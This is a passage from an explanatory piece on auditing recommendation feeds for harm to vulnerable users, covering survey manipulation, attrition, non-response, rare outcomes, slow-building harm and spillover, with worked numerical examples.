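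Lubin and colleagues propose asking the same questions in a survey that the company doesn't run. If the company's survey showed harm falling from 11% to 8% while the outside survey stayed at 11%, the monitor would have good reason to investigate. The monitor should also decide when the questions appear and inspect the holdout's software. These checks would make tricks harder to hide, though they wouldn't stop all of them.

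A platform could also improve its score by driving vulnerable users away. Suppose 520 of the 4,000 users on the current feed (13%) are harmed, compared with 10% in the holdout, so the platform is in breach. If 200 of the 520 quit and the auditor surveys only the users who remain, the rate drops to 8.4% and the platform passes. Medical researchers avoid this error by counting everyone they assigned to a treatment, including those who stopped taking it. The auditor would similarly have to contact people who had left the platform.

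Some of those people may feel better for having left, and the standard should count that. But others may have lost videos that were helping them recover. A rule against one harm can also cut off help. Lubin and colleagues note that critics blame part of an American opioid settlement for making it harder to get medicines that treat opioid addiction. The auditor should therefore report how many vulnerable users left each feed and ask them why.

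Non-response can have a similar effect. Suppose the true rates are again 13% and 10%, and that 40% of harmed users on the current feed answer the survey, compared with half of everyone else. The measured rates are then 10.7% and 10%, a difference of only 0.7 points, and the auditor misses a breach. If only 40% of harmed users in the holdout answered too, its measured rate would be 8.2% and the difference would be 2.5 points, close to the true 3. Low response is therefore most dangerous when it differs between the feeds. An auditor can check for this by choosing a few hundred non-respondents at random from each group and trying much harder to reach them, by phone or with a payment.

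### Harm the survey would miss

A survey of this size cannot measure rates of suicide, or even of hospital admission in most groups. At the invented rate of 10 self-harm admissions per 100,000 users a year, 4,000 users would have one admission every two and a half years. If the rate among vulnerable users were fifty times higher, each group of 4,000 would have about 20 a year, which is enough to detect a doubling but not a 25% rise.

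Lubin and colleagues propose measuring earlier signs instead, such as sleep, body dissatisfaction, suicidal thoughts and answers to short screening questionnaires for depression and eating disorders. These are common enough to compare, and some of them predict later illness. But a feed could reduce ordinary distress and leave the most severe cases unchanged, so a regulator would still need to investigate individual deaths and link health records for much larger groups where the law allows it.

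A 12-month comparison can miss harm that builds up slowly. If a feed raises reported harm by half a point for each year of use, every annual test will show a small difference, while people who have used it for eight years are 4 points worse off. To detect this, a company would have to keep some users on the reference feed for years, starting on the day they joined. Long-running surveys that compare users of different platforms are easier to arrange, but people who choose different platforms may already differ from each other.

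Harm can also spread from one group to the other. A teenager in the holdout may have friends on the current feed who send her diet videos or start dieting themselves. The current feed might raise the rate of harm from 10% to 14% among its own users and, through such friendships, from 10% to 12% in the holdout. The measured difference would then be 2 points and the platform would pass, although the true effect is 4 points.

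The usual remedy is to assign whole schools or towns to one feed, so that most friends are in the same group. This requires more people, because pupils at one school resemble each other. By the formula for effective sample size used earlier for videos, 4,000 teenagers from 40 schools would count as only about 1,300 independent ones if the similarity within schools were 0.02. Assigning whole schools or towns also doesn't remove the current feed's effect on creators, who make the videos it rewards, and those videos reach the holdout as well. To measure that effect, a company would have to give entire countries or language communities different feeds, and there are so few of these that it could detect only a large difference.
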